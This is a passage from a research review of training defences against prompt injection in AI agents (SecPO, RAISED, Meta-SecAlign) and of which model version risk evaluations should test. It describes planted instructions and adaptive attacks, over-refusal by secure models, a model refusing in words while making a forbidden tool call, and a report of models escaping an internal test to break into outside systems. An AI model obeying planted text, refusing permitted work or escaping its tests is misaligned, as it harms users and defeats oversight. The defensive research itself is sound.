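Sun and colleagues recommend having an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before users reach it. This needs no training, but the agent has to keep the history of those tasks, and a malicious user who can open an empty conversation avoids the protection. They tested only harmful requests, so it is unclear whether the number of earlier tasks also affects resistance to planted instructions.

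### Training on threats from users and tools

A model that learns to refuse harmful users does not necessarily learn to resist planted instructions. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* by training two instruction-tuned models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, in a simulated environment. They trained one version of each model only on threats from users and another on threats from both users and tools.

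The training rewards the agent for carrying out harmless requests at once, refusing malicious ones, and asking the user to confirm sensitive ones, such as deleting files. If a tool result contains a malicious instruction, the agent should alert the user and ask before doing anything else. A simulated user answers yes or no at random, and the agent earns the reward only if it follows the answer. The agent earns no reward for badly formatted responses.

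The table gives scores on InjecAgent, where lower is safer, and on two parts of BFCL that test tool calling, where higher is better.

| Model and training | InjecAgent | InjecAgent, harder version | BFCL | BFCL Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 36.8 | 54.2 | 95.3 | 75.2 |
| 7B, user threats | 26.7 | 32.8 | 84.3 | 54.7 |
| 7B, user and tool threats | 28.3 | 17.6 | 91.3 | 54.7 |
| 14B, original | 12.4 | 43.6 | 95.5 | 74.8 |
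| 14B, user threats | 51.4 | 34.2 | 68.5 | 32.2 |
| 14B, user and tool threats | 3.0 | 1.2 | 67.3 | 42.2 |

Training on user threats alone made the 14B model about four times as vulnerable on the standard InjecAgent test. One possible reason is that this training rewards immediate action on anything that looks harmless, and planted instructions often look harmless. But the same training made the 7B model safer, as well as the 14B model on the harder version of the test. Each condition has only one result, so the increase could be specific to that training run.

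Adding tool threats nearly eliminated successful attacks on the 14B model, at a high cost in ordinary tool use. Sha and colleagues write that the aligned models do not lose much on BFCL, but the 14B model's score fell from 95.5 to 67.3, and on the Live part from 74.8 to 42.2. (Their discussion misquotes several scores, so the figures here come from their tables.)

Adding tool threats to the training also weakened protection against user threats. On Agent-SafetyBench, a public set of risky tasks where higher scores are safer, training on user threats alone raised the 14B model's score from 31.9 to 88.8, while training on both kinds of threat raised it only to 43.5.

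The InjecAgent scores may also overstate the trained models' resistance, because asking the user to confirm counts as resisting the attack. An agent that asked before every action would get a perfect score. Asking for confirmation could also explain part of the drop on BFCL, where the agent is supposed to call the tool. A defensive prompt gave the original 14B model an even lower InjecAgent score, 0.1, but it also hurt tool use, lowering the BFCL score to 59.3.

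### Preference training step by step

Most instruction-priority training relies on the markers that separate the user's messages from tool results. The agent software prevents attackers from forging these markers in planted text. But Ye and colleagues found that models may respond more to the style of a text than to the markers, so training has to teach models to rely on the markers.

A defence called Meta-SecAlign does this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of learning from pairs of responses described earlier. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, build on it. One of their training examples works like this:

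1. **Context.** The user asks for a program that finds all prime numbers in a given range, and the accompanying data give the range as 4 to 20. The team adds a planted instruction to the data, disguised as a system note, which demands an anagram of "fire" at the end of the response.
2. **Desired response.** This is the program, which the original model wrote when it saw the request without the planted instruction.
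3. **Undesired response.** This is the anagram, "rife", which the original model gave when it received the planted instruction as its request.
4. **Update.** Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the program more probable and the anagram less probable when the planted instruction is present.

The size of the update depends on a margin, *m*, which measures how far the model already favours the desired response compared with the original model:

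*m* = β × [log(*P*(desired) / *P*₀(desired)) − log(*P*(undesired) / *P*₀(undesired))]

loss = −log σ(*m*)

*P* is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response given the injected context, and *P*₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−*m*), so it shrinks as the margin grows.

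Meta-SecAlign calculates *P*₀ by showing the original model the injected context, while SecPO shows it the clean context. Chen and colleagues argue that Meta-SecAlign's choice keeps the new model close to behaviour that the defence needs to change. SecPO instead compares the new model with how the original would behave without an attack.

Suppose a planted instruction shifts the original model's preference towards the anagram by 20 on the log scale. At the start of training, Meta-SecAlign's margin is 0 for every example, so each update has strength σ(0) = 0.5. SecPO's margin for this example is −0.1 × 20 = −2, so its update has strength σ(2) = 0.88. SecPO therefore makes stronger updates on the injections that most affected the original model, though each update points in the same direction as Meta-SecAlign's.

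### Training on stronger attacks

Meta-SecAlign trains on injections made from fixed templates, but a real attacker can keep rewriting an injection until it works. Chen and colleagues therefore used adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacks developed against it. For each training example, a second language model proposed eight injections per round for 30 rounds, using feedback from a judge, and the best of the 240 went into the training data. They did this with Llama 3.1 8B, then reused the injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

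| Qwen3.6-27B | Original | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attack success | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive attack success | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP-Bench, fixed attack success | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo, benign task success | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn, benign task success | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

DTaP-Bench and AgentDyn are newer sets of agent tasks. In the adaptive test, an attacker model had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 cases, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

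Meta-SecAlign looks almost perfect against AgentDojo's fixed attack but barely helped against adaptive attacks, which succeeded 63 times with it and 65 times without any such training. With SecPO, they succeeded seven times. Because there were so few cases, SecPO's true attack success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

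The stronger training attacks and the change to *P*₀ both helped. On SEP, a test of instruction following that doesn't involve agents, adaptive attacks succeeded 93.7% of the time against Qwen trained with Meta-SecAlign. Adding the stronger training attacks lowered the success rate to 60.9%, and changing *P*₀ as well lowered it to 13.3%.

SecPO did not make the agent ignore useful information in tool results. In one AgentDyn task, the user wanted a different pair of running shoes if the pair bought that day was rated below 4.0. The agent found that it was rated 3.2 and bought a better-rated pair within the budget. The training data contained no agent tasks, so both the resistance to attacks and the ability to use tool results generalized from simple requests like the prime-number one.

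Every version of Qwen tested on AgentDojo, including the original, also had a prompting defence that repeats the user's request, so the figures don't fully isolate the effect of the training. Reasoning was turned off throughout. The adaptive attacks used in testing came from different methods than the training attacks, but language models wrote them all, and a determined person might find other weaknesses.

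The attacks that still worked tended to present the attacker's action as part of the user's task. In one, the user asked the agent to repair a software environment. A project file contained a claim that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote code that used MD5, an insecure hash function. The agent repaired the environment and wrote the code. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, the agent also completed the user's task.

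Preference training also seems to help outside tool use, though the attacks tested there succeeded less often to begin with. In *OI-Bench*, Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026) added an extra option to multiple-choice questions, with text pressing the model to choose it, such as a threat of a zero score. This changed Qwen3-8B's answers from right to wrong at average rates of 12% to 18%, depending on the type of pressure. They found further training with DPO or reinforcement learning more promising than their other defences. Even a perfect defence would have lowered these rates by at most 18 percentage points, compared with SecPO's reduction of more than 70 in adaptive attacks on AgentDojo.

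### Legitimate instructions in tool results

Training a model to disregard instructions in tool results can prevent it from finishing the user's task. In an example from *RAISED*, the user asks an agent to change a password without asking for further help. The original model finds the verification code through its tools and changes the password. A model trained to resist injections stops at the same step and asks the user for the code. *RAISED* attributes such failures to one-sided training, which often penalises following a tool result's directions but seldom rewards it.

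The proposed remedy, published in October 2026, has two stages. First, the original model invents tasks in which a tool result legitimately determines the next step, solves them, and writes injections for some of the results. A copy of the model then trains on these tasks, with injections present about half the time. At each token, the copy learns to match the probabilities that the original model gave when no injection was present:

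loss = sum over tokens of KL(original on clean text ‖ copy on clean or injected text)

KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is 0 when they are identical. The method has no undesired response to train against. It aims to make the copy act as if the injection were absent while still following legitimate guidance.

The study compared this with SecAlign++, the recipe used to train Meta-SecAlign, but with much less training than the original recipe. It also tested spotlighting, which marks untrusted text in the prompt and needs no training.

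| Model and defence | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo benign task success | AgentDyn benign task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, none | 39.5% | 84.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B, spotlighting | 43.9% | 80.4% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B, SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B, RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, none | 5.8% | 88.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, spotlighting | 0.9% | 89.7% | 73.3% |
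| Qwen3.8-27B, SecAlign++ | 1.9% | 88.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, RAISED | 0.9% | 87.3% | 68.3% |

For Gemma, RAISED gave the same protection as SecAlign++ and kept almost all of the model's ordinary skill. It also raised the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%, so the agent was not avoiding attacks simply by stopping early.

Much of the benefit comes from the choice of training tasks. When Gemma trained on existing tool-use conversations, its success rate on AgentDyn's ordinary tasks was 48.6% after DPO and 55.5% after probability matching. With the self-written tasks, those rates were 55.6% and 60.0%.

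SecAlign++ does not cause this problem in every model. It did not lower Qwen3.8-27B's performance on these tests, and Chen and colleagues found that Meta-SecAlign slightly raised Qwen3.6-27B's success on AgentDyn.

Qwen3.8-27B also had low attack success rates before any defence was added, at 5.8% on AgentDojo and 4.2% on AgentDyn. Its developer's post-training may be responsible, but the study didn't include an earlier version of the model to compare it with. Spotlighting reduced the AgentDojo rate to 0.9%, the same as RAISED did, so further training may add little protection against fixed attacks for this model.

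It is unknown how well RAISED resists adaptive attacks. The team tried PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a particular model. For most combinations of model and defence, the attacker never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The team rightly did not count this as evidence of robustness. Chen and colleagues got PISmith to work on SEP, where it succeeded 94.0% of the time against Qwen3.6-27B trained with Meta-SecAlign and 1.8% of the time against SecPO. AgentDojo's fixed attack had succeeded only 2.2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, so RAISED's low rate on that attack doesn't show that it would resist an adaptive one.

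### Commercial models

Outside tests of commercial models usually cover the whole service, including any filters, as the b3 study did. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 11.3% of cases. This is close to the 8.8% for the SecPO model, but they describe GPT-5.5 as at least 100 times larger than that model and protected by several proprietary defences. Their result doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's resistance comes from the model itself.

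*Render Before Reading* reports a rate of 14.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. That study used only banking tasks, different attack budgets and some human attackers, so the figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the provider's safeguards.

Some recent commercial models are still highly vulnerable. The same attack succeeded in 90.0% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a published test of similar strength found an 86.0% success rate against GPT-5.2. The difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 suggests rapid progress at OpenAI, but GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning on and GPT-5.2 without it, and the company may also have changed its safeguards.

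A developer can run the same attacks with and without its added safeguards, but outsiders generally can't. A figure from a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, is therefore useful for judging safety training only if the developer specifies there whether those safeguards were on during the test.

In recent posts, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI report substantial progress against prompt injection, but Chen and colleagues do not consider the problem solved. One reason is that some secure models refuse too much ordinary work. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's harmless tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for the much smaller, undefended Qwen3.6-27B. Chen and colleagues inspected the runs and concluded that excessive refusals were a substantial reason for Claude Opus 5's lower score.

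## Which version of a model a risk evaluation should test

The attack success rate for GPT-5.5 applies to OpenAI's whole service, the SecPO rates apply to a downloadable model with extra training, and neither applies to a pretrained model. Anyone measuring a model's risk has to choose which version to test. In some of the pairs compared so far, the success rate differed more than tenfold between versions.

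### The argument against testing only pretrained abilities

An evaluator could test only the abilities that a model gained in pretraining, on the assumption that later training merely changes how the model uses them. The argument against doing so has three premises:

- Deployed agents run on post-trained models, and often on specialised ones.
- Post-training changes both a model's competence at carrying out an attack and its willingness to comply.
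- These changes differ between types of attack.

If the premises hold, a result from one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) doesn't carry over to the others.

The claim about deployment is mostly sound, because an agent has to follow requests and write valid tool calls, which post-training teaches. It is less clear how many agents run on specialised models, since Functionary shows only that such models exist. Pretrained weights also matter because other developers build on them, as the makers of Dolphin 3.0 did.

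There is good evidence that post-training changes both a model's competence and its compliance. Training on Hahm and colleagues' coding demonstrations removed most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals without changing its score on harmless tasks, and it greatly improved GLM-4's score on those tasks. But post-training only slightly reduced how often models obeyed instructions planted in code comments, so the pretrained models' results would have been a fair guide to the post-trained models' results.

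The claim about attack types has weaker support. The clearest evidence comes from a single training run, in which Sha and colleagues trained a 14B model on threats from users. The model became safer on Agent-SafetyBench but more vulnerable on the standard InjecAgent test. The evidence on moving from pretrained to post-trained models comes from separate studies. In one, post-training made models more likely to obey planted tool instructions. In another, models with instruction tuning handled harmful requests more safely than models without it. Nobody has published results for both attacks on the same pair of pretrained and post-trained models.

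A test of a pretrained model can't replace a test of the deployed one, though it may still be useful. The same is true of tests of any other checkpoint. For example, a company that tests an aligned chat model and then fine-tunes it to browse the web makes a mistake if it releases the fine-tuned model without testing it again.

### Understated, overstated and misplaced risk

A risk evaluation understates risk if it tests a version of the model that isn't capable enough to complete the attack. With planted tool calls, attacks on the pretrained Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in about one of 40 attempts, while attacks on the post-trained version succeeded in more than two of three.

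Poor elicitation, meaning too little effort to bring out what a model can do, causes the same error in post-trained models. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in the history of its safety policy that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts, though the company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. For example, a model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

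Testing an earlier version of a model overstates risk if the deployed version has since learned to resist attacks. For example, testing the original Qwen3.6-27B would overstate the SecPO version's risk from adaptive attacks about ninefold. But evaluators should test a model against adaptive attacks before crediting it with learned resistance, because Meta-SecAlign stopped almost all fixed attacks but few adaptive ones.

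Understatement and overstatement of risk can also cancel out. The hypothetical pretrained model described earlier had an attack success rate of 16% because it seldom wrote valid tool calls. A deployed model that writes them 95% of the time and complies in 17% of those cases also has a rate of about 16%. The pretrained model's result matches the deployed model's rate only by luck, and it will stop matching as soon as either model's formatting or compliance changes.

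Finally, an evaluation can miss risk by looking for failure in the wrong part of the agent's behaviour. A test that reads only the agent's text would overlook cases where GPT-5.2 refuses in words while making a forbidden tool call. Choosing the right checkpoint doesn't prevent this error, since the refusal and the call come from the same model in the same run.

A test can also miss harm by ending too early. Hofer, Fischer and Baader (2026), in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, object that b3 grades only a model's next output. The harmful tool call might come three steps later, or the agent might reach the same result through a different tool.

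### Weighting results by deployment

A single model usually powers several products, and one attack success rate can't describe them all. For example, a hypothetical company uses the same aligned model in three agents, one of which was trained further to complete office tasks.

| Deployment | Share of use | Attack success | Share × success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 0.6 | 5% | 3% |
| Coding | 0.3 | 20% | 6% |
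| Office tasks | 0.1 | 60% | 6% |
| All three | 1.0 | | 15% |

The weighted rate is 15%. An evaluator who tests only the customer support agent, perhaps because it has the most users, will report 5%. The office agent handles a tenth of the use but accounts for two fifths of the expected successful attacks.

Weighting by use assumes that attackers target each agent in proportion to its ordinary use. If they aim half their attempts at the office agent and divide the rest equally between the other two, the average rate rises to about 36%. The average also ignores how much damage each attack does. If a successful attack on the office agent does ten times as much damage as one on either of the others, that agent accounts for 87% of the expected damage, even with the original usage shares. The separate rates are therefore more useful than the average, because readers can weight them differently.

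Hofer and colleagues define a model's risk as the risk of the agents built on it, aggregated over a representative set of deployments, which supports this kind of weighting. They work for Snyk, a security software vendor with a commercial interest in showing that companies need outside security tests, but the definition is still reasonable.

Snyk's own score works differently from the example. Its team built four types of agent (a chatbot, a coding agent, a human resources agent and a personal assistant) and keeps the tools, data and instructions the same for every model. A language model acts as the attacker and revises its attacks in response to feedback. For each attacker goal, such as stealing a password, the team combines the attack success rate (ASR) with an impact rating from 0 to 9:

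risk = 1000 × min(2.5 × ASR, 1) × impact / 9

The result is rounded up to a whole number. Any success rate of 40% or more counts as the maximum, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. For goals with the highest impact, success rates of 5%, 20% and 60% would give scores of 125, 500 and 1,000.

Within each category of harm, Snyk then takes the square root of the average squared score, which gives high scores more weight. For those three goals the result is about 650, compared with 542 for an ordinary average. This weights results by severity but not by how often people use each type of agent. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra had an overall score of 83, but its scores for the four types of agent ranged from 91 to 152. The overall score therefore can't be a weighted average of those four scores.

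Snyk tests harmful content and bias only on the chatbot and assigns the same results to the other agents, reasoning that these behaviours depend mainly on the model. This could miss risks in the other agents, since every model in BrowserART was harmful more often as a browser agent than in chat. Although the BrowserART results include harmful actions as well as harmful text, they are a reason to test the other agents directly.

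Small differences in the published scores should also be read with caution. GPT 5.5 scored 92 and Terra scored 83, but Snyk does not yet report the uncertainty in its scores. Hofer and colleagues expect the ranking of models to hold when the attacker, tasks and types of agent stay the same. It may not hold if any of these change, since Sakib and colleagues reversed many rankings just by moving the attacker's text.

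### Reasons to test a model by itself

Testing every deployment is expensive, and the results can be hard to reproduce. A b3 evaluation needs 3,150 scored outputs per model. Each output comes from a saved threat snapshot, so the evaluation requires no working mailbox or bank account. Full agents also depend on software that changes often. Most of the successful *INFUSE* attacks failed when transferred to two commercial coding agents, and an update to either agent could change that result.

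This is a good reason to test a backbone model outside its product, especially when comparing successive versions, but it doesn't justify testing the pretrained version, which takes about as much compute to run as a post-trained model of the same size. As a compromise, Snyk's software can rewind an agent to the moment before it reads the planted text, so that each attempt starts from the same state, and then let the final attempt run to the end. This catches delayed harm but takes more compute than scoring a single output.

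When a model's weights are public, it makes sense to test a version without refusals, because anyone can download the model and remove them. Lermen and colleagues' agents completed more tasks with refusals removed than the aligned ones did, and that higher rate is closer to what a determined user could achieve.

A model with its refusals removed still isn't a true worst case. Removing refusals can damage a model, as it did with Gemma 3 27B, and an attacker could also train the model for a particular harmful task. An attacker could instead start from the pretrained checkpoint, give it tool-use training and never teach it to refuse. Yang and colleagues' pretrained models with search training were far less safe on harmful requests than their instruction-tuned ones. A realistic worst-case test might therefore start from a pretrained model, but it would have to include the training an attacker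 would add.

The worst-case argument also applies mainly to harmful requests. The victim of a planted instruction is usually an honest user, who doesn't want to make the agent easier to attack. Testing a refusal-removed model against injections would be useful if people deploy such models for ordinary work, but it wouldn't show how vulnerable the aligned version is.

Testing only the whole system may also credit the model for the safeguards around it. In the GAP benchmark, for example, an external rule enforcer reduced leaks without making the models themselves safer. A customer who used the same model without the enforcer would lose that protection. Running the same attacks with and without the external safeguards would show how much of the resistance comes from the model itself.

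### Capability tests and resistance tests

Official rules mostly concern capability tests, which measure what a model could do if it tried. Refusals interfere with these tests, because a model that declines to plan a cyberattack may still be able to plan one. A resistance test measures how often the deployed version does what an attacker wants, so refusals are part of the result.

Developers can avoid refusals in capability tests by using a helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. Unlike a pretrained model, it can normally use the chat format and tools. The choice of model depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

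| Question | Version to test |
|---|---|
| What could a malicious user achieve if refusals failed? | A helpful-only or refusal-removed model with good tools |
| How often do attacks succeed against a product? | The deployed model, with and without outside safeguards |
| What did a training step change? | The models before and after it, with the same tools and attacks |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assesses a model's capabilities and safeguards separately. For capability tests, the company uses the most capable settings, the best available agent software and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It may also fine-tune the model if it plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people may later find better ways to use the same model. Its assessment of safeguards includes whether refusals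 withstand attempts to get around them.

OpenAI followed this division when it assessed a model called Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws if it had the right tools and access, and discussed robustness against abuse under a separate heading. Testing models with reduced safeguards carries its own risk. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models were running with reduced safeguards when they escaped an internal test and broke into systems at Hugging Face.

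The rules on later training also focus on capability. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below its "High" capability threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. This rule is sensible for capability tests but would be poor for resistance tests, because fine-tuning can remove refusals without making a model more capable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, is somewhat broader. OpenAI may update its report on a model if further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities, or if the way the company uses or integrates the model materially increases risk. It also considers an update every six months for its most capable models.

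(The *Preparedness Framework* described here is version 2. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).)

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of that code, covers models rather than finished AI systems, but developers who sign it agree that their assessments should consider the software that others may foreseeably build the model into. They run lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life and a full assessment before release.

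According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the code requires developers to use methods that minimise under-elicitation and match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Examples include fine-tuning, tools and agent software. Matching both can require testing different models, because a misuser may have a version without refusals while ordinary customers use the aligned one.

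According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside evaluators should also have access under the code to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. A helpful-only model seems a better choice for this than the pretrained checkpoint, although the code, taken literally, could mean the pretrained checkpoint because it has had no safety training. A pretrained model that struggles with tools would produce the under-elicited result that developers should avoid under the code. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise checks its prompts, tools and agent software to make sure its tests bring out a model's full capabilities.

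The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a new assessment after six months of accumulated post-training improvements, and tests that matched the effort expected of real adversaries. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, has no rule on helpful-only models or elicitation. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with evidence about each covered model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Readers have to look in each report to learn which version of a model Anthropic tested and how.

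*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists Google DeepMind's policy among the nine with capability thresholds. A threshold by itself doesn't determine whether the company tests a helpful-only model or the released one.

The companies' policies also focus on catastrophic harm, so they provide little guidance on most of the attacks in the studies above. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has separate safeguards for malicious users and misaligned models, but no category for a third party who plants instructions in an email. A company could follow the framework fully without knowing how often its office agent forwards private messages to a stranger.
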